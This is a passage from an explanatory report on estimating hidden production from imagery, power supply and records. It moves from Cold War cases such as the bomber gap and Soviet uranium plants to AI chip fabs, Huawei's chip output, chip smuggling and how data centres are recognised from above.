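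The CIA had pictures of Bejucal, where the Soviets were storing nuclear warheads, and at the start of the crisis one of its briefers called it the "best candidate" for a nuclear storage site. Interpreters lost interest because it had only one fence, whereas similar sites in the United States and the Soviet Union had several. But a hurried and secret deployment might not follow the usual pattern. The interpreters also noted six strange-looking vans at Bejucal but did not understand what they were for. Soviet troops used specially fitted vans to move warheads from there to Sagua La Grande, starting on the night of 26 October. If the analysts had already had a confirmed example of such a van, they might have kept Bejucal on the list.

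They also mistook a bunker near Managua, south of Havana, for a Cuban store of conventional munitions. An interpreter's report of 27 October found "no apparent change" there, apart from vines growing on the fence. The bunker held nuclear warheads for FROG missiles, short-range weapons that Soviet forces could have used against an American invasion. Heitchue lists tactical nuclear weapons among the intelligence failures, along with nuclear torpedoes and the Soviet troops in Cuba, and judges that such errors would have been devastating for US forces if they had invaded.

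The interpreters were much better at judging the launch sites, where they could follow construction from day to day. On 27 October they told Kennedy that five of the six medium-range sites were fully operational, though they still didn't know where the warheads were.

### When a package identifies its contents

Standard shipping containers have since made much sea cargo impossible to identify from its packaging. International standards from the late 1960s fixed the dimensions of these steel boxes so that any suitable ship, crane or lorry could handle them. Most are 8 feet wide and 20 or 40 feet long, whatever they hold. Ships also stack them, so an overhead camera records only the top layer.

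The US Customs Service used intelligence reports, suspicious trading patterns and suspect paperwork to select containers for closer checks, according to the shipping news service Marine Link. Officers then scanned the high-risk containers and examined their seals. Each of these checks requires access to records or to the container itself, which an overhead photograph does not provide.

The effect of a standard container is easiest to see as a calculation of odds:

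odds after seeing the package = odds before × (share of bomber shipments that use this package ÷ share of other shipments that use it)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a ship is carrying bombers, or odds of 1 to 9. If bombers always travel in a particular crate and only one in a hundred other shipments uses it, seeing that crate raises the odds to 100 to 9, or about 92%. If the analyst instead sees standard containers, and bomber parts and other goods are equally likely to travel in them, the chance stays at 10%. Measuring the containers more precisely would not help, because they would still be equally likely with either cargo.

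A container's size still rules out some contents. An IL-28 fuselage was too long for a 40-foot box, and a sender who won't cut up a large object has to ship it in a special crate, under a cover or on an open deck. Smaller weapons give the sender more choice. Lewis cites a 2006 *USA Today* report that analysts had used cratology to identify eight C-802 anti-ship missiles on a transport plane bound for Lebanon. Each missile is a little over six metres long, so a sender could have shipped them by sea in ordinary 40-foot containers. Much smaller goods, including AI chips, fit in these containers too.

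Even a distinctive crate is weaker evidence if the sender knows someone is watching. The sender can ship it empty or fill it with something else, and it will look the same in a photograph. Analysts can be most confident when the object needs an unusual package, few other goods use that package, and the sender would find a disguise costly or has no reason to use one.

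## Estimating a factory's output from its floor space and power supply

An analyst who has identified an aircraft factory, or the crates that leave it, still doesn't know how many aircraft it makes. Cold War analysts tried to work this out from things they could measure from outside, such as floor space and electricity supply:

output = measured capacity × output per unit of capacity × share of capacity in use

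Photographs helped with the first quantity. For the second, analysts often had to use figures from factories at home, and they frequently guessed the third. The accuracy of their estimates varied widely. In 1956 American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have at least four times as many heavy bombers as it eventually did. Three years later, a CIA analyst estimated the power supply of a Soviet uranium plant to within about 10%.

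### The bomber gap

The "bomber gap" was the mistaken American belief in the mid-1950s that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in long-range bombers. It began at a 1955 air display in Moscow, where Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bisons, new four-engined jet bombers, past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of these estimates, this gave the impression of at least twenty aircraft. Analysts sensibly allowed for planes that were under repair or otherwise unavailable, but this doubled the inflated count, and they assumed that up to forty existed. The ten were probably every Bison built so far.

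To forecast the size of the fleet, analysts also needed a production rate. In the CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956), they relied increasingly on the postwar experience of American aircraft makers. They expected output to follow a "production acceleration curve", rising as a factory settled into making a new model. They mentioned the curve only for fighters, but their bomber figures rise similarly. They estimated that the factory had built 25 Bisons in 1955, 13 in the first quarter of 1956 and 16 in the second, for a total of 56 since production began. Evidence that arrived too late for the main estimate suggested that the factory had built fewer than ten Bisons in the first half of 1956, not 29, and that the total was probably no more than about 35.

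The longer forecasts depended even more on assumptions. In August 1956 the US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Bisons and 300 Bear turboprop bombers in operational units by mid-1960. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), the agencies acknowledged that such a forecast had to rest more on deduction than on tangible evidence. They had reasoned that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to attack the United States, that missiles would not be ready for several years, and that the leaders would therefore build bombers. An estimate of March 1956 had listed developments that could make this reasoning wrong, including a decision by Soviet leaders to concentrate on missiles, which they had made by the late 1950s.

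The agencies also considered whether the whole bomber programme was a Soviet hoax. They thought this unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union had not used easy ways to make its fleet look larger, but they could not rule out that they had deceived themselves.

To go from about 40 Bisons in mid-1956 to 500 in mid-1960, the Soviet Union would have had to build nearly ten a month, even with no losses. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, most of the intelligence community thought in early 1959 that production had fallen to about one a month, while the Air Force thought it was two. The CIA later put the average for 1960 at slightly under two a month.

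The forecasts came down year by year. John Eisenhower, the president's son, compared two of them for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*:

| Year of estimate | Heavy bombers forecast for 1960 | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 800 | Analysts expected the Soviet Union to rely on bombers until it had enough missiles |
| 1957 | 400–600, including tankers | Production had fallen short of the 1956 forecast |
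| 1958 | 100–200, including tankers | Soviet leaders had probably decided against a rapid build-up of existing models |

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, according to the CIA's history. As late as August 1962, the CIA's *Revision of Estimated Soviet Strength in Heavy Bombers* put 100 to 120 Bisons in operational units, more than the factory ever made. Analysts would have done better to keep the 1954 estimate, which predicted about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, than to revise it after the air display.

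The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases in July 1956, and the photographs showed no Bisons. There could still have been Bisons at other bases, and by the following May the CIA believed that 35 to 45 were in operational units. The U-2 photographs, which usually get the credit for closing the bomber gap, were strong evidence against a large existing fleet, but they could not show how many bombers the Soviet Union would build over the next four years.

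The forecast of 800 therefore remained in place for many months after the first photographs. According to the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957, but in May there were probably only 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears. The officials responsible agreed that this cast doubt on the 1960 figure, but they preferred to wait several months for more evidence and publish a new forecast alongside those for submarines and missiles.

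The estimates affected American spending. US Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the production goal for the B-52 heavy bomber from 17 to 20 a month, and later cut it to 15. Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reported that Wilson said American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. Some members of Congress suspected that the numbers had been adjusted for political reasons, either to win money for the Air Force or to save money. The CIA could not answer them without revealing the U-2.

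American analysts made a similar mistake with missiles. In 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1962. In April 1960 the CIA (1960) still could not identify a factory that was producing them in series, and had no direct evidence of how many the Soviet Union would build. It kept the production estimate because most of the available information was "generally consistent" with it, but that information would also have fitted a much smaller programme. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the country, the agencies reduced their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

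### Measuring the Bison factory

Interpreters could measure a factory much more reliably than they could guess its production rate. The Bison came from Plant No. 23 at Fili, in western Moscow. In the CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957), analysts began with German aerial photographs from September 1942, which gave a roof area of about 2.1 million square feet. They added 280,000 for upper floors, based mainly on reports from former prisoners of war and ground photographs, and 420,000 for three large buildings completed since the war. The total was about 2.8 million square feet, or 260,000 square metres.

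Only about 7% of this was the final assembly area, which was in the middle of one building and measured about 480 by 400 feet (146 by 122 metres). The analysts had no information about the layout inside. They also did not know what the three new buildings were for, but noticed that construction of two of them had begun at about the same time as Bison production. They guessed that these two made subassemblies and that the third made wings or fuselages.

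The CIA analysts did not convert the area into a number of bombers. The result would have depended on how long each bomber spent in the assembly hall. A Bison was about 50 metres across the wings and 47 metres long, so about six would fit in the hall without overlapping. The plant could finish six a month if each spent a month there, about thirteen if each spent two weeks, and three if each spent two months. The 1956 forecast required nearly ten a month, which was physically plausible, so an accurate measurement of the hall would not have exposed the error.

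A factory's floor space gives an upper limit on its output, which may be lower if the factory is short of engines, skilled workers or orders. The CIA's *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959) suggested that the Soviet Union might be building heavy bombers at a very low rate to preserve its production capacity and keep its skilled workforce together. Plant No. 30 in Moscow delivered no Beagle light bombers for several months in 1956, probably because it was changing to a new model. Multiplying the plant's floor area by a normal production rate would have overestimated its output for those months.

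The upper limit also depends on how much output each square metre can support, which changes over time. AIA's *Aerospace Facts and Figures, 1961* (1961), the American industry's yearbook, estimated that aerospace companies then needed half the floor space they had occupied five years earlier, and that this need would halve again within three years. Companies were moving from building aircraft to research and missile work. An analyst who applied an American ratio from 1956 to a Soviet plant in 1961 could have been wrong by a factor of two, even with accurate measurements.

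The later history of the Fili plant supports Maynard's view that plain buildings are the least informative kind of image. In the CIA's *Moskva Airframe Plant Fili 23 Moskva, USSR*, interpreters found that the floor space had increased again, but they had to look at the aircraft on the adjoining airfield to learn what the factory was making. Those sixteen aircraft included twelve Hook helicopters and no Bisons.

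### Tracing the power to a uranium plant

Electricity was a better guide to output at the plants that enriched Soviet uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% for weapons. Early plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and get through slightly more often, but each barrier increases the concentration by less than half a per cent, so the plant has to repeat the step thousands of times. The compressors use a lot of electricity and run day and night, because stopping them would disturb the whole sequence, so Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA nuclear analyst, could treat output as directly proportional to power.

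These plants were also good subjects for photography. Each side of the U-shaped main diffusion building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about 800 metres long. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls expecting good pictures of a Soviet plant to reveal its power and cooling-water consumption, layout, size and any new construction. To get them, he persuaded an Air Force colleague to propose flying a B-25 bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea, but the State Department refused permission in December 1949.

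The estimate of the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, in the Urals, began with a photograph in the Soviet weekly *Ogonyok* of the control room for the Urals electricity network. Lowenhaupt writes in *The Decryption of a Picture* that his colleague Charles Reeves showed it to him in August 1958. A board on the wall represented power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the picture were missing. Reeves had once controlled Boston's power supply from a similar room, but he had never seen a Soviet one and did not know what the symbols meant.

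Reeves first recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had published a diagram of its connections. Soviet publications also described two 220-kilovolt lines from the station to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could trace them across the board and name the places they reached. One station had eight dots that seemed to represent generators and another had five, the same numbers a British delegation had counted when it visited both the previous year. From these matches, Reeves established that the board covered most of the region and showed mainly high-voltage lines.

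Reeves then had to find where the power for the atomic plants went. A Soviet anniversary book mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura, farther north, "to Sverdlovsk". He measured 102 miles along the railway on a map and reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead of Sverdlovsk. Balloon-borne cameras had photographed strips cut through the Soviet forest for power lines, and the width of a strip helped him judge how many lines it held. A picture from a balloon recovered from the water in Iceland showed that the line from Nizhnyaya Tura bypassed the industrial city in between. Lowenhaupt concluded that the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the two atomic sites.

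Reeves remembered using 103 Soviet newspaper and journal references, four reports from visiting delegations, eleven from returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. He worked out that ten high-voltage lines fed the Verkh Neyvinsk complex and used the capacity of the lines and power stations to calculate the power flow. In April 1959 he put the plant's supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%, which was about half of Oak Ridge's consumption. He estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30%, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym.

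A U-2 photographed Verkh Neyvinsk that July. From the substations in the pictures, analysts concluded that Reeves's figure was only about 10% too high, which would make the true supply roughly 900 megawatts. Cloud covered Kyshtym, so the flight could not test the less certain estimate. Lowenhaupt was describing a colleague's success, and the check was itself an American estimate, since nobody had a Soviet meter reading. But the photographs were evidence Reeves had not used, and they also confirmed most of his layout of the substations. To work out how much enriched uranium the plant made, analysts also needed to know how efficiently it used electricity and how highly it enriched the uranium.

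Reeves's method worked partly because a large power supply is hard to hide. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the Soviet Union built its nuclear cities in dense forest and left them off maps, but the forest made the cleared strips under the power lines easier to find. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945-70* (2007), a reprint of the article, adds that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre producing material for bombs.

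Cooling equipment could also give a clue to output, if analysts could count it reliably. In the CIA's *Somewhere in Siberia*, an analyst recalls asking scientists who had visited a Soviet reactor site how many cooling towers it had. Their answers ranged from two to five. The count mattered because six towers had been under construction in 1957, presumably three for each of two reactors, and the number in use might indicate how much of the plant was running. A clear photograph would have shown how many towers there were, but not how much heat each was removing.

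### From diffusion to centrifuges

The rule that output is proportional to power held only while the process stayed the same. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began using gas centrifuges on an industrial scale at Verkh Neyvinsk itself, and by the early 1990s centrifuges had replaced diffusion altogether. A centrifuge spins the uranium gas very fast, so the heavier molecules gather near the wall and the lighter ones can be drawn off separately. Each machine separates the isotopes far more than a diffusion barrier does, and it needs very little power to keep spinning because its rotor turns in a vacuum with little friction.

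Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the amount of uranium and how highly the plant enriches it. A mature diffusion plant uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and a modern centrifuge plant about 50. At the diffusion rate, 1,000 megawatts running all year would produce about 3.5 million SWU. Centrifuges could do the same work with about 20 megawatts. Reeves's margin of error was plus or minus 150 megawatts, so he could have missed a centrifuge plant with the same output as Verkh Neyvinsk.

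During a changeover, the old rule could even show output falling when it was rising. Suppose a plant of that size shut down half its diffusion equipment and installed centrifuges capable of 3.5 million SWU a year. Its power consumption would fall from 1,000 to about 520 megawatts, but its output would rise by half. An analyst still using the diffusion rate would report that production had fallen by nearly half. Data centres present a milder form of this problem, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

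France publicly made the same change, from diffusion to centrifuges. The Georges Besse diffusion plant in the Rhône valley used as much electricity as up to three nuclear reactors produce, while its centrifuge successor on the same site needs about one-fiftieth as much. An analyst could recognise the first plant partly from its power supply and the cooling towers that removed the compressors' heat, but the second needs neither on that scale.

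Centrifuge halls can also be much smaller and plainer. In November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors, including the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, a new enrichment plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Their hosts said it had 2,000 centrifuges and a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. At modern efficiency, a plant with that capacity would need only about 50 kilowatts to run its centrifuges, and even several times that would be normal for an industrial building. Satellites could photograph the long, blue-roofed hall, but outsiders learned what was inside only when North Korea let them in.

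## What imagery shows of chip factories and chip shipments

A factory that makes advanced chips is much harder to hide than North Korea's centrifuge hall. Chip factories, or fabs, print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. They do this in clean rooms, where filters remove almost all the dust, and they need large supplies of power, purified water and gas. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. Finding the fabs is therefore much easier than working out how many AI chips they make.

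### A fab from above

Planning documents for new fabs contain the measurements that Bigelow wanted in an industrial key. NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* describes four memory-chip fabs that Micron plans near Syracuse, New York. Each would cover about 111,000 square metres, half of it clean room, and stand 45 metres high. Each would also have a utility building of 41,000 square metres, an electrical yard of 16,000 square metres, and a gas yard with columns 52 metres tall to separate nitrogen, oxygen and argon from the air. The site would also need several water-treatment plants, stores for hazardous chemicals and parking for 11,600 vehicles.

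The gas columns and water-treatment plants help to distinguish a fab from a data centre. Both have large halls, substations, cooling equipment and backup generators, but a data centre doesn't need purified gases, and it needs much less parking because it employs far fewer people. Factories that make display panels are harder to rule out because they also use clean rooms, purified water and bulk gases. In Maynard's terms, a fab has only "single-threat" features. The columns, for example, show that a plant separates gases, but not what it uses them for.

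It is even harder to tell a memory fab from a logic fab, which makes the processors that do the calculations, because both need much the same services and the machines that differ are indoors. NIST expects the foundations, shell and other exterior work on each Micron fab to take about a year, after which most of the activity moves inside, out of a satellite's view. In the draft schedule, builders finish the fourth fab in 2041 but the site reaches full production only in 2045, so an analyst who assumed full output once the roof was finished would overestimate production for years.

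### The fabs in Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 of Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, the southern Chinese city where Huawei has its headquarters. The Planet Labs images show a huge complex under construction since 2022, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* adds that the three plants shared a "distinctive style". The images therefore show that someone built three large plants quickly, and the common style suggests that the same organisation may have planned them.

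The more important claims came from people familiar with the project, who told the newspaper that Huawei ran one of the plants, which would make 7-nanometre processors for its phones and its Ascend AI chips. "7-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers generally mean more transistors in the same area. Reporters also visited the district. The newspaper linked the other two plants to SiCarrier, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and SwaySure, which makes memory. In their summaries of the story, heise online describes Huawei's plant as in operation, while OODA Loop writes that Huawei was still building the production line.

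Other sources disputed who owned the supposed Huawei fab. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that it was probably SwaySure's, in which case it would make memory instead of AI processors. Nobody disputed that the buildings existed, but the images could not show who operated them or what they made. Tsai and Li also cite South Korean reports that Huawei controls at least 11 fabs through companies that do not publicly acknowledge the connection. Local governments own or back most of those companies, so an analyst needs company records or informants to link them to Huawei.

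Imagery is more useful for finding physical connections between plants. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes a bridge between two fabs that belong to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. An automated track inside the bridge can carry wafers between the buildings. The United States restricted exports to one fab because it made advanced chips, but the other could still import equipment to make older types of chip. Patel and his co-authors, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, conclude that the two are effectively one fab. The bridge is good evidence that SMIC could share production between them, but imagery doesn't show which wafers cross it.

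### From wafers to AI chips

To estimate a fab's output of AI chips, an analyst has to multiply several quantities:

chips per year = wafers per year × share used for AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the die yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging joins the dies and memory into a finished chip, and some chips fail at this stage too.

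Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month with its advanced technology by the end of 2025. The example below assumes that SMIC uses a fifth of this capacity for the 910C.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
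|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 540,000 | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |
| Share used for the 910C | 20% | Assumption |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | Area of the die and of a 300 mm wafer |
| Die yield | 18% | Assumed rate of defects |
| Dies per chip | 2 | Chip design |
| Packaging yield | 80% | Epoch AI's assumption |

The result is about 620,000 chips a year. It falls to 310,000 with 10% of the capacity instead of 20%, and rises to about 3.5 million with 40% of the capacity and a die yield of 50%. The highest estimate for the same buildings is therefore 11 times the lowest.

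A satellite image helps with only the first factor, and only slightly. As at the Bison factory, floor space sets only an upper limit on wafer output, which also depends on which machines are inside and how the fab uses them. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so it exposes some layers several times on older ones, reducing the number of wafers it can process. Equipment purchases are a better guide than floor space. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also warned that a company could deliver machines to a warehouse and later move them into a restricted fab.

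Analysts can learn a chip's die size and manufacturing technology by taking it apart. Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) says that in December 2025 the research firm TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone and found that SMIC had improved its process. SemiAnalysis later measured the spacing of the metal wiring in the phone's processor as 32.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. The finest commercial satellite images are about ten million times too coarse to show that spacing.

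Yield is harder to discover, and it depends heavily on die size. If defects occur at random, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−defects per unit area × die area). Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. The same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working, or 18% of dies the size of the 910C's.

Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer fits about 143 of these dies, and 35% would work at the same defect rate. Each wafer would then provide enough dies for 25 chips instead of 7 with no visible change to the fab, although each chip would have less computing power than a 910C.

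The calculation can also expose mistakes in published estimates. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies a month. But 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, before SMIC discards any, so the figure makes sense only as millions a year.

Despite US export controls, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of the dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. That was enough for more than 1.4 million 910Cs, if all the dies worked. An analyst would have missed these dies even with perfect measurements of every fab in China.

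Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 varied by a factor of four. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while sources familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei alone. McGuire treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, but Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI has since used 800,000. According to its methodology, Epoch AI compiles its Huawei figures from other analysts' estimates, so its agreement with Patel and colleagues is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be.

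### Why memory can limit output

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the logic dies. Without enough memory, working processors stay in storage. The number of finished chips, before packaging losses, is therefore the smaller of two results:

- working logic dies ÷ logic dies per chip
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

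Huawei's 910C chip uses eight memory stacks. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs that year if it had enough memory for all the logic dies that China's advanced fabs could supply. With so little memory, doubling the number of logic fabs would not have increased the number of finished chips.

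Huawei had avoided this limit for a while by using imported memory. China bought about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, before US controls fully took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. A stockpile like this can sit in ordinary warehouses and lets a company finish more chips than its current memory suppliers could support.

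Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million AI chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million for the year, mainly because Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 that doesn't need HBM. About 750,000 of the chips use slower memory similar to that in phones, which Patel and colleagues did not expect Huawei to adopt on this scale. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use the remaining HBM stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025. Domestic HBM supports about 240,000 chips, close to the earlier forecast, and newly smuggled HBM supports another 80,000.

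CXMT's factories are easy to find, and its site in Hefei is among the largest memory plants in the world. But the company allocates less than a tenth of its wafers to HBM in 2026 and uses the rest for ordinary memory. Epoch AI expects its HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses the memory. Together, the gradual growth and the delay reduce its estimate of how many AI chips Huawei could make with domestic HBM in 2026 by a factor of four. Even an accurate count of CXMT's machines in December would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how many AI chips Huawei had finished that year.

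The uncertainty about Huawei's output matters less for the world total. The 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips for 2026 have that of 23 million. If Huawei made twice as many chips as expected, it would still produce less than 8% as much computing power as Nvidia. But an estimate of what China could train without foreign chips would be off by a factor of two.

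### Counting chips through company accounts

Finished chips travel by ordinary air freight, and even complete servers ship in packaging that reveals little about what is inside. Analysts therefore count AI chips mainly from financial records.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public ledger of the main chip designers' sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products, uses executives' remarks to divide it among chip models, and then divides each amount by an estimated price to estimate the number sold. The prices are uncertain because large customers negotiate discounts and some buy complete servers instead of separate chips. Epoch AI prices the H100 and its successor, the H200, at $22,000 to $35,000, depending on the year.

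Nvidia's sales figures offer a rare check on Epoch AI's estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million H100-generation chips and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025, excluding sales to China. He counted each Blackwell die separately, and each chip has two, so the actual number of Blackwell chips was 3 million. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million H100-generation chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. Both estimates are far more accurate than any estimate of a fab's output from its buildings.

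Other companies disclose less. Google designs its own AI chips and doesn't publish how many it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's chips. Most of the 90% ranges in its ledger stay within a factor of about 1.5 of the central estimate in either direction. Epoch AI aims to count chips when they are ready for installation, which may be some time before they run in a data centre.

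Customs records can help trace where chips go. They give the value and declared destination of goods, but their broad categories can combine AI servers with other computers. A dishonest exporter can also misdescribe the goods or send them through a third country. Neither customs records nor company accounts follow individual chips after the first sale. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement that would close this gap by requiring states to report the location and unique identifier of each advanced AI chip.

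### Smuggled chips

A smuggled Nvidia chip usually appears in the ledger, because Nvidia sold it to someone, but its recorded location or owner is wrong. Smuggling therefore has little effect on estimates of how many chips exist, but it can greatly affect estimates of how many a particular country has.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad:

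| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate for legal imports has the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies. These imports include nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, a chip with reduced performance for the Chinese market, but the H20s add only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting chips without identifying the model would therefore be very misleading.

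A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is correct to within a factor of ten, and would be "shocked" if it proved much more accurate.

For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, that smugglers took roughly 140,000 chips into China. The range is 17,500 to 780,000, a factor of about 45. For 2025, ChinaTalk first estimated 240,000 H100-equivalents, then raised the figure by 30%, to 312,000, after learning of one alleged plan by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

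The Supermicro case also suggests how much computing power can be shipped in unrecognisable cargo. At $40,000 each, $2.6 billion would buy 65,000 chips. If they were all Nvidia B200s, they would provide about 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than 60% of the computing power at OpenAI's Abilene site in March 2026. A data centre that held them would be large enough to photograph, but an analyst who relied on official sales records might assume that its owner could not have obtained enough chips to fill it.

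Analysts have even less evidence about smuggled memory. Epoch AI counts any monthly revenue above the normal level at two allegedly involved distributors as sales of smuggled HBM. It then assumes that the memory sells for $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of it goes to Huawei. Some of the extra revenue could be legitimate, and other smugglers may not publish accounts. Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative".

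### Cargo that analysts can still recognise

A data centre's power and cooling equipment is much easier to recognise in transit than its chips. A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes and may need a special railway wagon, a trailer with many axles or a ship with heavy cranes. Large gas turbines and some cooling units are also too big for standard containers. Analysts can identify such equipment by its size and shape, sometimes even under a cover.

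Steelworks, fabs and ordinary electricity networks use transformers similar to those at data centres, so a transformer arriving at an unknown industrial site is only weak evidence of a data centre. Its arrival is more useful evidence at a site analysts have already identified, where it may show that the owner is about to add capacity.

A satellite is also unlikely to pass over while a lorry is carrying a transformer or cooling unit. Analysts are more likely to see the equipment while it waits at a port or after it reaches the building, where it may stay outdoors for decades.

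## Recognising AI data centres and keeping a register of them

Most of a data centre's transformers, generators and cooling units sit outdoors, and analysts use them to tell it from other large buildings. Epoch AI's key has three features: cooling equipment outside the hall, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Many other buildings have one of these, such as a hospital with generators or a steelworks with a substation, but a warehouse seldom has all three.

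Analysts record the sites they identify in a register, much as the CIA did with foreign factories. Epoch AI's register is public, and by late November 2026 it had 99 entries.

### What the features look like

The Federation of American Scientists gives a fuller description, based mainly on American sites:

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
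| Data hall | Very large building with a flat, pale roof | 10 m for the outline | Warehouses look the same |
| Cooling units | Rectangular blocks with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls | 50 cm; about 30 cm to count small fans | Some designs have no visible fans |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in evenly spaced rows, without fans | 50 cm | Few distinctive details |
| Substation | Grey slab with transformers and metal frames | 50 cm | May be indoors, or may supply a neighbour |

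A large building with lorries and loading bays along its walls, but no cooling units or generators, is probably a warehouse rather than a data centre.

The image resolution needed to recognise cooling equipment depends on the equipment's size. The cooling-tower fans at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 metres across, so each spans eleven pixels at a resolution of 50 centimetres but only about half a pixel at 10 metres. Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water, while air-cooled chillers blow outside air over coils using many fans, each usually less than a metre across. Such a fan spans about three pixels at 30 centimetres and fewer than two at 50 centimetres.

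Analysts also have to tell backup generators from a site's main power plant. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks and square air filters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photography in April 2025 showed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, when xAI had permission for 15. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

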